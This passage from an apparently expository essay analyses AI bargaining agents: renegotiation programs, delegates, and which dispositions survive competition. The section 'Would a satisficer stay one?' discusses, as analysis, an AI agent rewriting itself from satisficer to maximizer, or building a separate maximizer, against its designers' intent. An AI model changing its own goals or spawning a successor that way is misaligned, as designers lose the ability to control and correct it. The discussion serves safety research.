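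A *renegotiation program* starts by bargaining just as hard. If both sides could do better than the result, and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise the original result stands. In the example, both could propose the third slot, which gives each person 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a maximizer never loses by adding this step, provided other programs respond to the new program as they would have to the original. They consider this assumption plausible because the step changes nothing for partners that don't take part.

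But the programs may propose different improvements, which would bring back the original problem, so each program announces a set of improvements it would accept, which can depend on the other program. The set includes outcomes that are good for its own side but leave the other side with no more than it would have got anyway, or with its worst *efficient* payoff if that is higher. The other side therefore can't use these outcomes to get better terms. If both programs include them, each side gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example.

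The value of this guarantee depends on how bad a failure would be. When Ann and Bill divide a pie, the guarantee adds nothing, because the worst efficient outcome for Ann is that she gets none of it, the same as she gets with no deal. If a breakdown would also start a fight that leaves each of them at −0.5, the guarantee replaces this with at least 0, but they may still lose the pie. It wouldn't prevent war in Fearon's example, because each state expects 0.4 from fighting, which is better than surrendering the whole territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in games with conflicting interests, maximizers can always have beliefs that keep them from improving on the guaranteed minimum.

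So tolerance may not be needed to prevent conflicts so destructive that both sides would rather surrender. Two satisficers with aspirations of 0.4 would still divide the pie, which the guarantee doesn't do.

The result also requires that agents can read and verify each other's programs, know each other's payoffs, and are certain that a partner won't punish them for accepting more improvements. The last assumption is doubtful, because Bill might make harder demands if Ann's program has made failure less bad for him. Ann could accept the extra outcomes only from partners who don't respond in this way, but her program would then have to work out how Bill's would have behaved if hers didn't accept them.

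### Would a satisficer stay one?

An agent that can rewrite itself may not keep the disposition its designers gave it. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content with any plan whose expected utility reaches a certain level. If E is the expected value and U is the agent's utility, then

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists),

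because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Whatever plan the satisficer has, it could therefore do at least as well by becoming a maximizer that carries out the plan. If rewriting itself is easier than working out a complicated plan, this may be its simplest way to reach its target. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers can reliably rule out such changes.

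One reply is that the inequality allows a satisficer to become a maximizer but gives it no reason to. If it can already reach its target, changing and staying the same are both good enough. A commenter, BruceyB, answered with a case in which only changing is good enough. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a second stage, where she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10, which raises her expectation to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

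A bargainer could face the same choice. Suppose it wants to average 0.45 of a pie, but half of its partners never offer more than 0.4, and the others start at 0.45 but will go up to 0.5. If it accepts every 0.45, it averages at most 0.425, so it needs to bargain harder to reach its target.

Sally could also get her 9 by deciding in advance to turn down the first prize, without rewriting herself. Armstrong accepted this but took it to mean that a satisficer that plans ahead would often behave like a maximizer anyway. But the example depends on a demanding target. Sally wants 9, which is the most she can expect, and she could have reached 8.5 without changing herself.

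Another commenter objected that the threshold belongs inside the utility function, since an agent that gets no utility from a tenth paperclip has no reason to become one that wants it. Armstrong replied that this satiable agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their dispute was mostly about words.

Armstrong's inequality can fail when other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer. He mentions this only in passing, but it is the most important qualification for bargaining. A conditional satisficer among others of its kind gets 0.083 per negotiation, but would get 0.070 if it became a maximizer and they noticed. If its partners were instead honest with everyone, it could raise its payoff from 0.083 to 0.111 by becoming a maximizer. So whether a satisficer has a reason to stay one depends partly on whether its partners can recognize maximizers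 and how they treat them.

Several replies to Armstrong point out that even a satisficer with good reasons not to change might build a separate maximizer and leave the work to it.

### Who would send a tolerant delegate?

People and companies already bargain through delegates whose interests differ from their own. Schelling saw this as a source of power. A driver's threat to sue over an accident may not be believed, but an insurance company's threat is more credible because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

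Principals can also gain from sending a delegate that cares more about extra money than they do. In the earlier example of risk aversion, Ann got a third of the pie under the Nash solution because her utility was the square root of her share and Bill's was equal to his share. If she sends a delegate with the same utility function as Bill, or convinces him that her own is the same as his, she gets half.

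In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied two parties who divide a single good under the Nash solution, where neither may claim to enjoy risk. They showed that each party does best to claim that its utility equals its share, whatever the other claims. If both do this, each gets half and nothing is wasted. Parties can therefore exaggerate how much they want and still reach a deal.

Exaggerating the least a party will accept is more dangerous. Suppose each principal can send a soft delegate, which will accept as little as 0.4 of the pie, or a tough one, which insists on 0.6. Two soft delegates split the pie equally, a tough one gets 0.6 from a soft one, and two tough ones get nothing. A principal does best by sending a tough delegate to meet a soft one, and a soft delegate to meet a tough one. If the principals randomize in equilibrium, each sends a tough delegate 20% of the time. The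 talks then fail 4% of the time, and each principal gets 0.48 on average, compared with 0.5 if both always sent soft delegates.

In this game, the risk of meeting another tough delegate keeps some delegates soft. Chatterjee and Samuelson's trading game has no such restraint, because a principal does better by sending a maximizer whatever the other principal sends. Principals could agree to use tolerant delegates there, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. To prevent this, they would need a way to inspect each other's delegates, or delegates that are tolerant only when the other side's are.

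### Which dispositions survive?

Competition could remove tolerant agents even if no principal chooses toughness. Suppose developers copy agents in proportion to their earnings in the trading game, and maximizers can recognize honest traders. If 99% of the agents are honest with everyone and 1% are maximizers, the maximizers become the majority after 15 rounds of copying. Eventually nearly every agent is a maximizer, and the average payoff has fallen from 0.083 to 0.070.

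This assumes people notice which agents earn more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the employees with the weaker model didn't notice they were getting worse deals. If clients judge agents by whether a deal looks satisfactory, competition may remove tolerant agents slowly or not at all.

Conditional satisficers are much harder to displace. They get 0.083 from each other and 0.070 from maximizers, while maximizers get 0.070 from everyone. If recognizing partners doesn't reduce their payoff, even a few conditional satisficers do slightly better than the maximizers around them. If it reduces their payoff by 0.002 per negotiation, they do better only when they make up more than about 15% of the population.

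Conditional satisficers are also vulnerable to agents that are honest with everyone. These agents avoid the payoff lost to recognition, so among conditional satisficers they earn 0.083 instead of 0.081. As they spread, maximizers can return by exploiting them. Conditional satisficers could prevent this by exploiting the unconditionally honest agents themselves, as PrudentBot would, but then unconditional tolerance would fail even among agents that are tolerant with one another.

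Economists have studied more generally how preferences survive when they don't aim directly at material success. In work that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began in 1992, preferences guide what people do, and the material results determine which preferences spread. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that stability depends on whether people can observe each other's preferences. If they can, only efficient outcomes can be stable; otherwise, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game between people who maximize their material payoffs.

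The ultimatum game shows why it matters whether proposers can observe what a responder will accept. Suppose proposers can offer 0.4 or 0.1 of a pie, and some responders refuse 0.1 while others accept anything. If proposers can tell the two types apart, they offer 0.4 to those who would refuse 0.1, and only 0.1 to the rest. The responders who refuse low offers therefore do better and spread.

If proposers can't tell responders apart and 90% of responders would refuse an offer of 0.1, they offer everyone 0.4 except by mistake. If one offer in twenty is 0.1 by mistake, responders who refuse it average 0.38 and those who accept it average 0.385, so the group that accepts slowly grows. Once that group makes up more than two-thirds of responders, proposers do better by offering everyone 0.1, and the responders who refuse it get almost nothing.

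When proposers can observe responders, the responders who survive are those who refuse bad offers. A responder known to be content with 0.1 gets only 0.1. Being observed therefore protects a satisficer with a firm minimum, but not one with low aspirations.

Tolerant agents have better prospects when interests are aligned. Dziubiński and Roy studied a population whose members play coordination games and switch between satisficing and short-sighted optimizing, depending on which has done better recently. The optimizers can die out, in which case everyone reaches the efficient outcome, or both kinds can persist, in which case the population is only partly efficient. As in Roy's model of a single pair, the satisficers do well because they don't settle for a poor outcome.
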